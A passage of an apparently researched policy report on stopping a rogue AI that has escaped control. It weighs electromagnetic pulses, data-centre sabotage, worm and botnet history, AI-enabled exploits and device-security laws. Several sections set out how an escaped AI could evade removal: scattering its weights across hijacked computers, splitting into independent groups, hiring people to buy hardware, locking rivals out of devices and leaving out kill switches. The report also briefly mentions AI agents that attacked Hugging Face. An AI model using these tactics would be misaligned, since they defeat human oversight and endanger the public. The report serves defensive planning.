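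The pulse would be self-defeating if it hurt people's ability to fight the AI more than it hurt the AI. Vermeer gives the example of an AI that survives in shielded robots or restores itself from backups while people have lost their computers, telephones and electricity. The assumption that the pulse would hurt the AI more looks the weakest on technical grounds, because hospitals and water systems depend on exposed power lines.

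Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating. Vermeer writes that without communication and credible signals of intent, the operation would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike. The pulse would be unlikely to prevent a nuclear response. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which examines how far AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, argues that even elaborate attempts to disable a whole arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch in retaliation.

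The assumptions also conflict with each other. If the AI had spread around the world, the United States would have to detonate the most weapons over the most countries, which would maximise both the collateral damage and the risk of retaliation. If the AI were in a few known places, those problems would be smaller, but, as Vermeer points out, responders could cut the power there instead. It is hard to think of a realistic case in which HEMP would be the best choice.

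### Sabotage and strikes on data centres

An attack on a particular data centre would harm far fewer people. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed an international moratorium on advanced AI under which member countries would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Vermeer left such strikes out of his study because he thought they would be difficult to carry out globally.

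*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for attacks of this kind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival could either use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and expecting this should discourage anyone from starting one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

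Their example escalation ladder has five levels, and they think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They wrote mainly about projects that a rival still controls, so the last column of the table covers how each level might work against an escaped AI.

| Level | Examples | Possible use against an escaped AI |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings | Finding copies |
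| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often | Slowing copies at one site; stealing the weights would create another copy |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, attacking data centres or their power plants | Stopping a site until its staff repair it |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants | Destroying the copies at a known site |
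| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Destroying many known sites, at the price of a war |

The proposal depends on data centres being easy to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground one against hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and could bring total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers might still get in. They suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

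Relying on sabotage is in tension with ordinary security. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect model weights from terrorists and criminals, but many of the software flaws that would let a foreign government into a data centre would also let criminals in or an AI out. Sabotage could also damage the systems keeping a dangerous model under control. For instance, a government that crashed a rival's monitoring software might cause the escape it was trying to prevent.

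### Objections to mutual sabotage

Many of the objections concern how a government would know when to attack. Hendrycks has suggested a red line of thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that this would leave very little time to respond. AI is also taking over research gradually, so a country could approach the red line in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know less. The proposal would use the threat of sabotage to get inspectors into a rival's data centres, but MIRI points out that a government might already need those inspectors to know when to carry out the threat.

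Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but automated research in a foreign data centre might look from outside like any other heavy use of chips.

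Dispersed projects make this harder. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article on a site that Hendrycks edits, notes that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing leading models, some at several sites. Counting chips and data centres can also mislead. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Conversely, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, conclude that the country was close to superintelligence, and attack.

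The same article describes how this uncertainty could lead to an early attack, as each government might expect its rival to strike as soon as it suspected a breakthrough, and so decide to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information could cause a war, but say that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposal. They argue that agreed steps, inspections and regular talks would reduce it. This is a reasonable defence of the inspections and talks, but a less persuasive one of preparing attacks, since a government with sabotage plans ready can act on a mistake more quickly.

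Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined country. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never halted them. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the same proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that stopping voluntarily would harm a country about as much as being sabotaged, since it would lose its project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that the threat is still useful if it slows the project, makes it more expensive or pushes it towards safer methods. Against an escaped AI, however, delay is useful only if responders can use the time to find the remaining copies.

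Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that a victim of sabotage could reliably identify its attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage prevents a dangerous project whether or not anyone knows who did it. They are right that stopping the project doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, but a country that blamed the wrong rival could start a war with it.

### How a shutdown could turn into a war

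An AI emergency would probably happen between governments that already distrust each other. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race between the leading AI powers, particularly the United States and China, to intensify. Suppose the United States found copies of a rogue AI in several Chinese data centres and sent malicious code to disable the power plants supplying them. Chinese officials would see foreign hackers causing blackouts and might not know about the AI or believe it existed. The ladder puts attacks on power plants below the use of missiles, but the country attacked might not agree. The American generals' warning about cyberattacks suggests that such an attack could bring a nuclear response.

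Even a domestic shutdown can affect other countries. In August 2003, failures that began in Ohio blacked out about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A deliberate power cut would be safer if operators first separated the two countries' grids, but a neighbour that relied on imported electricity could still run short. Cutting off a major internet exchange would also disrupt foreign banks and hospitals. An electromagnetic pulse would be much harder to confine, since a burst 75 km above Paris would have London, Brussels and Berlin within its line of sight.

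The measures could also stop governments from explaining their actions to each other. Officials' private networks often share cables and buildings with the public internet, and a pulse could damage equipment at both ends of a call. Nuclear explosions in space also threaten satellites. Starfish Prime left a belt of radiation that disabled several satellites over the following months. Governments would then know less about each other's actions just as they had to decide whether an attack was under way.

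A false alarm on 25 January 1995 suggests how this could go wrong. Scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights, and it looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. One fear was that it carried a warhead that would explode high up and blind Russia's radars with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officials activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes, they could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

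Some experts doubt that Russia came close to retaliating, partly because relations with the United States were fairly good at the time. But the alarm involved a single unarmed rocket. An attempt to cover even a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would be a real attack involving about 150 nuclear explosions.

### Lowering the risk

A rogue AI differs from a rival's AI project because the government of the country where it is running may also want to stop it. Governments could therefore agree that each would shut down the machines on its own territory, and that others would ask it to do so before acting themselves. A request to cut the power to one building is much less likely to start a war than an attack on that building. The host government might refuse, or might want to keep the AI for itself, so the agreement would also have to specify what evidence the requesting government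 should provide and how quickly the host should answer.

Existing rules on advance notice offer a starting point, but they are too slow. A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires at least 24 hours' notice before the launch of a long-range ballistic missile. An emergency notice would have to arrive within minutes, and the 1995 alarm suggests that it should go directly to the people who watch for missiles as well as to diplomats. Notice would work much better for a power cut or network shutdown than for a nuclear explosion, which another government might treat as an attack even if it had been announced. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty also bans its members from setting off nuclear explosions in space.

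Hotlines need to keep working during the shutdown. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A version for AI emergencies should have links that do not depend on the public internet, and code words kept on paper so that an AI could not easily impersonate an official. Officials on both sides must also be willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

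Several suggestions from Hendrycks and colleagues would help even if governments rejected mutual sabotage. They recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people, and letting inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also mention "joint off-switches", which would let several states disable a project together, but do not explain how they would work. Requiring two governments' consent would make a switch harder to misuse, but it would also let either government block its use.

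Governments could also reduce their incentive to attack early by making themselves less vulnerable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States strengthen its AI industry against disruption and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough could wait for better evidence before acting. Against a rogue AI, the equivalent preparations would include making devices harder to take over and giving hospitals backup power, neither of which threatens anybody. Governments could also practise the shared procedures, perhaps by each disconnecting one data centre on an agreed date while the other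 checked that the warning had reached the right people.

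## How worms and botnets spread and how they are removed

Shutting down a data centre would not affect copies of a rogue AI on hijacked computers elsewhere. The decades-long history of worms and botnets is the best available evidence of how quickly such copies could spread and how hard they would be to remove.

### Mirai

In 2016 three young American men built a botnet called Mirai out of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. It grew in a loop:

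1. An infected device tried random internet addresses until it found another device that accepted remote logins.
2. It guessed the login from a list of about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords.
3. If a guess worked, it sent the address and password to a server that the attackers ran.
4. A second server logged in and installed Mirai on the new device, which then began its own search.

Each device infected with Mirai stayed in contact with a command server, which the attackers could use to order all the devices to flood a target with traffic. Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and had about 600,000 at its peak. On 21 October 2016, attackers used a Mirai botnet against Dyn, a company that ran domain name servers for many well-known websites. Twitter, Netflix and others were hard to reach for much of the day.

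Mirai ran only in a device's working memory, so restarting an infected camera removed it. But other infected devices kept searching for targets, and often reinfected the camera within minutes if it still had its factory password. A regional blackout would have the same weakness, because infected devices outside the region could reinfect those inside it as soon as the power returned.

Mirai's command server was another weak point, because the infected devices received their targets from it. But Mirai's builders had published its code, and other people used it to set up botnets that kept running after the builders were arrested. A rogue AI could give each copy of itself enough instructions to keep operating without a command server.

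### WannaCry and NotPetya

Worms can get into neglected cameras by guessing factory passwords, but they usually need an exploit to break into well-maintained computers. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) trace the two most damaging worms on record to the leak of one exploit, EternalBlue. Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly spent nearly a year developing it to attack a flaw in the way Windows shared files. It gave an attacker full control of a computer without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft released a patch that fixed the flaw in March 2017, but many people had not installed it by April, when hackers who had stolen EternalBlue published it.

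WannaCry, apparently the work of North Korean hackers, began spreading on 12 May. The worm encrypted the files on each infected computer for ransom, searched the local network and random internet addresses for other computers with the same flaw, and copied itself to them. It infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, with the number of infections doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at $1–4 billion.

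The WannaCry worm stopped because of a kill switch that its makers probably never meant anyone to use. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact a gibberish web address and stopped if it got a reply. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed the address and registered it for a small fee, which ended nearly all the encryption. Nobody outside the group that wrote the worm knows why the check was there, though Hutchins thinks the worm may have escaped before it was finished.

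The switch only protected computers that could reach the address. Some internet providers and firewall operators may have left their users exposed by blocking the address, thinking it was part of the attack. Shutting down the internet that afternoon would have disabled the kill switch on every computer already infected. A dead man's switch would instead have stopped any copy that lost contact.

A worm's designer can leave such a check out, or make the worm obey only messages signed with a secret key. A rogue AI trying to keep running would have no reason to include a switch its opponents could use. Halstead and Righetti calculate that WannaCry would have reached 8 million computers after another six hours of steady doubling and 78 million after ten. They consider these figures too high as forecasts, because a worm slows as it runs out of new targets and people unplug their machines. But even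 a much slower worm could have spread too fast for a government that needed a day to agree on a response.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian hackers planted it in accounting software that about 80% of Ukrainian firms used. It then spread inside each firm's network, partly with EternalBlue and partly with passwords it found in the memory of infected computers. A patched computer could therefore still catch it from an unpatched one. The worm got out of Ukraine through international companies with offices there, although it did not spread from one network to another over the internet.

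NotPetya infected roughly 670,000 computers, though that figure depends on an anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine. The damage was probably around $10 billion. One study that Halstead and Righetti rely on found $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies that the worm hit directly and $7.3 billion in lost revenue further along their supply chains. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data. One backup server, in Ghana, survived because a blackout had taken it offline shortly before the attack.

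### What hijacked devices would give an AI

Almost any hijacked device could help an AI disguise itself. If the AI relayed messages through a home router, investigators who traced them would find an innocent household. Such devices are plentiful. Jacobs reports in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* that one botnet grew from 74,000 Android TV devices in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2025. Its operators used it to fake clicks on advertisements, which suggests that a botnet could also earn an AI money.

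An AI could easily find storage on home computers, but cameras have very little. It could split its weights into one-gigabyte pieces and keep several copies of each on different machines. The stored weights would not run until a person, or another copy of the AI, reassembled the pieces.

Compute is much harder to get. One of the largest models that anyone can download is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. According to *2.8 Trillion Parameters And No Partnership Label* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI, the model uses about 104 billion of them at a time. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and the hardware has to read about 52 gigabytes (GB) of them to produce one token (a word or part of a word).

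The table gives rough, typical figures for each kind of device, for a setup in which the devices form a chain and each holds one part of the model and passes its result to the next. Over home internet connections with upload speeds of about 10 megabits a second, each transfer would take around 0.06 seconds.

| Device | Memory the AI could use | Memory speed (GB a second) | Devices needed | Time per token |
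|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security camera | 0.1 GB | 1 | 14,000 | 15 minutes |
| Home router | 0.25 GB | 2 | 5,600 | 6 minutes |
| Home computer | 8 GB | 50 | 175 | 12 seconds |
| High-end gaming graphics card | 24 GB | 1,000 | 59 | 4 seconds |
| Data-centre server with eight Nvidia H100 chips | 640 GB | 27,000 | 3 | A few hundredths of a second, on a fast local network |

A botnet of cameras and routers would not be useful for running a large model. All 600,000 devices in Mirai together could have held about 40 copies of the model, each producing around four tokens an hour, and the devices' slow processors would have reduced that rate further. A more efficient arrangement than a chain might help, but not enough to make the botnet useful.

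A botnet of home computers could run the model, but linking them would achieve little. A single computer with a fast two-terabyte drive could read the weights as it needed them. At 5 GB a second, it would produce a token about every ten seconds, or a page of text in nearly two hours. The chain of gaming cards would take about 40 minutes a page, but it would stop whenever one owner switched off their computer. If each computer were on 95% of the time, all 59 would be on together only about 5% of the time, so the AI would need many spare computers.

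These speeds are for one task. A chain can work on dozens of tasks at once, each at a different link, and a large botnet could run many chains. An AI could therefore do a lot of slow work in parallel, such as searching software for flaws. But a single job that required 100,000 tokens in sequence would take four days on the gaming cards, which is far too slow for the AI to react to people trying to remove it.

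Smaller models need far fewer gaming cards. Mistral Large 4, a French model whose weights became public in October, has one trillion parameters, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the same compression, it would fit on 21 cards. A model with 30 billion parameters would fit on one and run at a normal speed.

Hackers already seem to be looking for hardware of this kind. *InferD* (2026) describes a decoy that imitates a computer running AI models and records what intruders request. They mostly requested models small enough for consumer graphics cards, though the decoy probably attracted intruders looking for small models because it imitates software used mainly for those. An AI could likewise look for machines that their owners had already set up to run a model and left open to the internet, rather than start with ordinary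 home computers.

### Would scattered copies matter?

People who worry about rogue AI disagree about whether anyone could completely remove one that was running on scattered hardware. The pessimists point out that millions of powerful graphics cards are privately owned and that nobody keeps a register of them. Some companies rent out servers with hardly any identity checks. An AI with money could hire people to buy equipment or set up a fake start-up to do it. It could also divide itself into dozens of groups that used different suppliers and security methods, so that finding one would not expose the rest. None of these tactics requires superhuman ability, and governments have struggled for decades to eliminate insurgents and criminal hackers organised in this way.

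Others accept much of this but doubt that such an AI would achieve much. The more machines it used, the more payments, traffic and electricity use investigators could notice. Companies and governments would have far more compute and could run their own AI systems against the rogue one. Blocking payments for servers may be easier than preventing the crimes that raised the money. Governments could also track new chips, and the AI would fall further behind as its old ones wore out.

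The two sides are partly answering different questions. A complete shutdown looks very difficult, because a single computer with a large drive can store the whole model. But an AI running only on such computers would be much weaker than the same model in a data centre. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own hardware, which was far better than any home computer they could have hijacked.

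The optimists' case is strongest for household devices and weaker for rented servers, where an AI could run at full speed. It also depends on responders continuing to remove copies for years. A few surviving copies might do little harm until better software let them run on ordinary computers, or until one got into a data centre.

### The risk of AI-enabled worms

How many computers an AI could hijack depends on how well it can break into them. Halstead and Righetti study a related danger, in which people use AI to write worms that destroy data. They leave out worms that build botnets and worms that rewrite their own code after release, so their estimates are of little use for judging how much damage a rogue AI would do. But the estimates are directly relevant to how well it could break into computers, which is the skill it would need most.

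They argue that the main obstacle to building a major worm is obtaining what they call an elite exploit. Such an exploit must work without any action by the victim, let the attacker run any program, give at least administrator privileges, and affect more than ten million systems. The best evidence for this is the timing of the 2017 attacks. WannaCry appeared within a month of the leak of such an exploit and NotPetya within three, whereas Halstead and Righetti's data contain no other major worm since 2009. The other parts of these worms were cheap, since comparable ransomware now sells for about $1,000.

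However, state hackers carried out both attacks, although thousands of lone hackers had access to the same leaked exploit. WannaCry was also full of mistakes. Writing a good worm is evidently hard even with the exploit, and Halstead and Righetti accept that less skilled attackers might still be unable to write one with help from an AI that could only find exploits.

The risk model divides potential attackers into five classes. In the table, "willingness" is the chance that at least one member of a class would release a data-destroying worm within a year if it could. The figures are medians from the authors, the experts and the forecasters they surveyed.

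| Attackers | Rough number | Willingness (authors / experts / forecasters) | Already able to do it (authors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 1 million | 99% / 90% / 99% | About 0% |
| Individual professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 85% / 85% / 99% | About 0% |
| Criminal and terrorist groups | 100–1,000 | 4% / 60% / 90% | 0.1–5% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 5–60% |
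| States such as the US, China and Russia | About 5 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 90–100% |

Each class's chance of attacking, *p*, is its willingness multiplied by its ability. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₅). Multiplying that by the likely damage gives the expected cost per year. For the strongest states, the paper's figures give a chance of about 3% a year, so an attack that did $10 billion of damage would add about $300 million to the expected annual cost.

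The table shows that the people most willing to release a destructive worm are currently the least able to write one, which is why better AI could matter so much. The model is crude for this group because it gives every hacker in a class the same skill level, when a few unusually good ones might succeed long before the rest.

To estimate the effect of AI, Halstead and Righetti imagined a model that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Between July 2025 and January 2026, 21 people answered the first wave and 17 answered the second, which included only four experts. The researchers chose experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study.

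The median expert estimated a 41% chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 if such an AI were available to everyone, about three and a half times the chance without it. The median superforecaster estimated 15%, a threefold rise. Under the study's risk model, such an AI would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

Respondents gave much higher totals when asked about all worms together. The median expert expected $15 billion of damage a year without better AI and $67 billion with it. Halstead and Righetti find the first figure implausible, because major worms have cost only about $1 billion a year on average since 2009. Because there were so few respondents, their agreement that risk would rise severalfold is more useful than the dollar amounts. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worst case would cause about $150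 billion of damage, based largely on scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's in which a worm encrypts tens of millions of computers.

The survey also asked when AI would reach this level. The study's summary gives median answers of 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters, although a later chapter puts both one year further out. Both groups answered before Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Mythos also wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently patched flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

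Halstead and Righetti do not think that AI has reached their threshold, partly because Anthropic has not released a version of Mythos without safeguards. None of the exploits they reviewed met all four of their criteria either. One gave complete control of a computer without any action by the user, but only on FreeBSD, an operating system that few servers use. Even so, they now consider the forecasts conservative. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. That average is for general ability and may not hold for writing exploits, but if the gap there is similar, 2029 would seem too late an estimate.

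Better AI also helps defenders, who can use it to find flaws and write patches, but people take time to install the patches. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect the risk to rise for two weeks to three months after a new model comes out, and are unsure what happens later. Most respondents thought that giving software companies a four-month head start would reduce the risk, though several doubted that four months was long enough.

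### Cleaning up

Defenders have often taken botnets away from their operators but have rarely cleaned all the infected devices. Conficker, which used the kind of exploit Halstead and Righetti describe, infected roughly ten million Windows computers from 2008. Every day it generated a new list of web addresses and checked them for commands. A group of companies and researchers registered or blocked the addresses in advance. When Conficker's makers switched to a list of 50,000 addresses a day, the group arranged for registries around the world to block those too. By then the botnet had attracted so much attention that its makers never used it for a major attack.

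Conficker was successfully contained but not eradicated. About a million computers were still infected six years later, although a patch had existed since before the worm appeared. A worm that gets no orders does little harm, so owners had no reason to notice it. Leftover copies of a rogue AI could be more dangerous because they might not need orders to act.

Sometimes the authorities clean devices themselves. In December 2023 a court in Texas let the FBI access hundreds of American home and office routers without first asking their owners. Hackers working for the Chinese government had been using the routers to disguise attacks on critical infrastructure. The FBI tested its commands on routers of the same models, then deleted the malicious software and blocked the infected routers from contacting the botnet.

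The operation worked, but the block on each router lasted only until its owner restarted it. Many of the routers were too old to receive security updates, so the hackers could infect them again. Removing a rogue AI from routers in fifty countries would also require legal permission in each country, or a willingness to break into foreign devices without it.

Seizing the command servers is quicker, but it can leave the devices open to reinfection by others. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged an Oregon man with running a botnet that had knocked the social network X offline. Jacobs reports that the authorities' action freed as many as 95,000 devices, and that rival operators raced to capture them. One rival botnet, Aisuru, took more than a quarter and used its devices in some of the largest attacks on record. If several criminal groups were competing with a rogue AI for the same devices,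 shutting down one group's botnet could help the AI expand. Responders would do better to fix the devices' security weaknesses while seizing the servers, which is much easier if manufacturers have made the devices simple to update.

### Software that hunts other software

An automatic clean-up could be much faster. The third of Vermeer's last resorts, after electromagnetic pulse and an internet shutdown, is to release self-spreading software that fights the rogue AI on the machines the AI has taken over. He describes two versions.

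"Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power with pointless calculations, leaving little for the AI. They would have to break into computers and keep changing so that the AI could not wipe them out. Ideally, they would also contain a kill switch for use after the crisis, but Vermeer treats this as optional because the AI might find the switch and use it first.

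A "hunter/killer AI" would instead search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need enough skill and independence to beat an opponent that adapts, but people would also have to keep control of it. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. He also argues that the hunter would have one big advantage, because its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to use whatever hardware it could find. The figures for home computers support him, since a hunter on data-centre servers could produce hundreds of tokens in the time a rogue AI on home computers took to produce one.

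Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than his other two options, but calls them highly speculative. A simple version appeared in August 2003, when a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Within days, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, that entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Welchia was also programmed to remove itself in 2004.

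Welchia looked for new computers by sending out huge numbers of test messages, which clogged the networks it was meant to help. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and an internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Its author had no way to slow it down after releasing it.

Blaster was also easy for Welchia to remove, because it did not defend itself and left open the flaw through which it had entered. But Mirai shut out rival software as soon as it took over a device, and a rogue AI could do the same by patching each computer it took over. Vermeer acknowledges that his tools would work only if the AI had not protected its machines in this way.

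Digital vermin seem the worse of the two ideas. Welchia consumed network capacity by accident, while the vermin would deliberately consume computing power, including on computers that hospitals and responders needed. Both tools would also break into machines in other countries, whose governments might take this for an attack. Vermeer suggests releasing the tools first and then restricting the internet to contain what was left, but a hunter could not follow the AI onto a network responders had already cut off.

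Software updates could do much of a hunter's work more safely on computers that their owners still control. Microsoft stated in 2021 that 80–90% of Windows patches were installed within a month, according to Halstead and Righetti. The company could use the same update system to send out a tool that detects and deletes a rogue AI, without breaking into any computers. The tool would not reach computers on which the AI had turned off updates, so people would have to clean those by other means.

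## Making devices harder to take over

Mirai infected cameras and routers by guessing factory passwords, and WannaCry infected computers whose owners had not installed a two-month-old patch. Fairly cheap measures would have stopped both, and several governments now require some of them. Lawmakers mostly had criminals and spies in mind, but the same measures would leave a rogue AI with fewer machines to use.

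### Which step each measure blocks

To infect a device, a botnet has to find it, get in with a password or an exploit, and install its own software. That software then contacts other machines to receive commands or to find more devices to infect.

| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A different password for each device | Guessing the login | Exploits and stolen passwords |
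| Automatic updates | Exploits for flaws that the manufacturer has fixed | Flaws that the manufacturer has not found, and the wait before a fix arrives |
| A stated support period | Nothing directly, but buyers can avoid devices that will soon stop getting updates | Flaws that people discover after the period ends |
| Memory-safe code | Exploits that make a program read or write the wrong part of the computer's memory | Weak passwords and errors in a program's logic |
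| Isolation by the internet provider | Orders from outside, and searches for new victims | The infection itself, and other devices in the same home |

In older languages such as C, a mistake can let a program write data outside the space it has reserved. An attacker who controls that data can often take over the machine, which is how EternalBlue worked in Windows. Newer, memory-safe languages such as Rust reject most of these mistakes before the program runs. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24%, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in safer languages. They left most of the old code alone, so a company can get much of the benefit without rewriting everything.

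Patching only some of the vulnerable computers can still slow a worm considerably. At WannaCry's early pace, infections would grow a thousandfold in 12 hours. With half of the vulnerable computers patched, a worm searching at random would find victims half as often, and infections would grow only 32-fold in the same time.

Automatic updates also carry a risk, because whoever controls a company's update system can reach all its customers. NotPetya's makers got into Ukrainian firms this way. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with no attacker involved. Companies can reduce these risks by storing update-signing keys offline and by sending each update to a small group of devices first, though this delays urgent fixes.

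### The rules in Britain, the EU and the United States

Britain's security rules for consumer devices took effect on 29 April 2024. *Regulations*, the government's guidance for businesses, lists three requirements. Manufacturers may not use universal default passwords or easily guessable ones, such as passwords numbered in sequence or based on public information like the device's network name. They must publish a way to report security problems, and they must state the minimum period for which they will supply updates. However, the law doesn't set a minimum support period or require automatic updates, so a company that honestly promised a few months of support would comply.

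The law firm Cooley, in *European Tech Regulation*, lists fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, plus up to £20,000 for each day a breach continues. The authorities can also recall products. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, which enforces the rules, promises a "pragmatic and proportionate" approach and does not appear to have announced any fines.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering almost any hardware or software that connects to a network, including laptops and phone apps. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, products that go on sale from 11 December 2027 must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. Where it suits the product, security updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. Manufacturers must normally provide updates for at least five years. Companies that break these rules could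 be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These deadlines are listed in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. An online platform passes the reports to national response teams. Markovic (2026) confirmed in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was running by mid-September. It is too early to judge enforcement. The Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

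These reports would come too late to stop a worm as fast as WannaCry, but they would be more useful against an AI that spent weeks quietly taking over routers. The platform would also be an attractive target for that AI because it holds details of unfixed flaws. ENISA has built in measures to protect confidentiality, and in exceptional cases the authorities can delay sharing a report.

The United States has only a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, which the Biden administration announced in July 2023. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, paused work on it in June 2025 because UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead it, had ties to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). UL Solutions stepped down in December 2025. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*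 (2026) names the non-profit as the replacement and states that the government will not pay for the work.

The label is still some way off. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* that Olivia Trusty was taking charge of the rollout. In November, the FCC was still asking for comments on the label's design and on how to check products after sale (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*). The security standards and testing methods are also unsettled, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*. The FCC has declined to shield participating companies from lawsuits, so some may decide that a public promise about security is not worth the legal risk.

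### Devices that people already own

The biggest gap in these rules is the devices already in people's homes. Under the EU Act, a product that went on sale before 11 December 2027 is exempt from the security requirements unless somebody substantially modifies it after that date. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the reporting duties still apply to such products. A manufacturer may therefore have to report that attackers are using a flaw in an old camera, even though the Act doesn't require it to fix the flaw.

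If devices last ten years and people replace them at a steady rate, only a fifth of the devices in use in the EU would meet the new requirements by the end of 2029, and half by the end of 2032. Going by GovAI's survey, AI that can help ordinary hackers develop elite exploits may well arrive before then.

The British rules also exclude most desktop and laptop computers, along with medical devices, smart meters, vehicles and car chargers. Most home computers get regular updates anyway, but excluding them is strange from an AI safety perspective, because they are the household devices best able to run an AI model.

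Japan has tried to deal with old devices directly. In 2019 a government research institute began trying about 100 common passwords on devices at some 200 million Japanese internet addresses, after parliament changed the law to allow it. When a password works, the institute tells the internet provider, which warns the owner. This can find devices that no product law covers, but they are secured only if their owners act on the warning.

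### Isolating infected customers

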